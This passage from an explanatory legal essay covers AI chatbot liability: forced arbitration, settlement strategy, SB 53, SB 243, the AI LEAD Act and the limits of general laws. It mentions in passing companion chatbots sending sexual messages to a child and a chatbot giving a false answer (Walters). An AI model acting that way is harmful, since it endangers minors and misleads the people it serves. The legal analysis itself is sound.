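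**Danger before release.** California's suit against OpenAI concerns an attack that happened. If a company discovers a danger in its own tests before release and keeps quiet, nobody has yet bought the model or been harmed by it, so most of the old laws do not apply. SB 53 would require a large developer to assess the danger and report it to the state, but not to stop using the model unless the company's own framework requires that.

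### Arbitration and settlement

Even where an old law fits well, a user's claim may not produce a public ruling, because the terms of service may require arbitration. In arbitration there is no jury, each side usually has to hand over fewer documents, and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes these arbitration clauses enforceable, and most of them also forbid class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act overrode a California rule against bans on class actions. Suppose a companion app overcharges 300,000 subscribers by $40 each. Together they have a $12 million claim, but few people would go to arbitration alone over $40.

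Children and bereaved parents have better ways to avoid the arbitration clause. In most states a minor can cancel a contract, and in many states parents who sue over a death bring a claim of their own, which they never agreed to arbitrate. But they may have to fight over whether the clause binds them before anyone considers what the chatbot did. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testified that Character.AI had tried to use terms her son accepted at 15 to send her case to arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100.

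Congress ended forced arbitration for sexual assault and harassment claims in 2022. According to Mollenkamp, the law professor Myriam Gilles told a Senate panel that the gaming platform Roblox reads that law as covering only a "completed physical assault," not online conduct. A companion company could make the same argument about sexual messages to a child, and might add that no human sent them. Hawley and Durbin's arbitration bill would avoid that dispute when the victim is a minor. The AI LEAD Act would void terms that restrict where or how any injured person can sue under it.

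Because users accept the terms, arbitration clauses mostly affect them, and they are the people product liability fits best. The grandmother and the plumber never accepted the terms, so they can go to court, but they have weaker claims or face other defences.

Cases that do reach court can settle before they set a precedent. Garcia and the other families settled in January 2026, leaving only one trial judge's preliminary order on whether a chatbot is a product. The law professor Marc Galanter explained in 1974 that a company that expects to be sued often can settle the cases it is likely to lose and fight the ones that may produce a favourable rule, whereas a family with a single case cares only about that case. OpenAI fought *Walters*, where the false answer had done little damage, and won a ruling that other companies now cite.

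The 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco will be harder to keep out of public view. A single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them, though it would not bind other courts unless an appeals court agreed.

### The case for relying on general laws

Judge Easterbrook's objection to a "law of the horse", meaning a separate body of law for a particular subject, still has force. Courts and agencies have applied general laws to chatbots faster than legislatures have passed new ones. California's 1967 wiretap act now covers AI that takes pizza orders, and the FCC applied the term "artificial voice" in the 1991 robocall act to cloned voices without an amendment.

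The robocall act's restriction on autodialers shows how narrow wording can fail. Congress defined an autodialer as equipment that uses "a random or sequential number generator". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read those words literally, so equipment that dials from a stored list of customers generally falls outside the definition. The 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act could also become too narrow if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing. California's legislators expected this and told a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the legislature would have to pass any changes.

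Critics also say that detailed rules protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. This criticism is fair for SB 243, which gives a five-person companion startup the same duties as OpenAI, but weaker for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The frontier laws' penalties may instead be too small to deter large companies. The maximum first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, which may be less than it would cost to delay a release.

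A new statute can also weaken older claims if companies persuade juries that obeying it was enough. California's legislators anticipated that argument in SB 243 by making its duties additional to those under other laws. The AI LEAD Act would let a court consider compliance without treating it as a complete defence.

General laws adapt through lawsuits, which need an injured plaintiff. Lawsuits are a reasonable way to decide what a companion chatbot owes a teenager, because there will be many cases with detailed records, and judges can correct each other's mistakes. They work much worse for a catastrophic risk, where the first case might come after the disaster. A judge also can't set up an office to receive incident reports, or order every developer in the state to send them.
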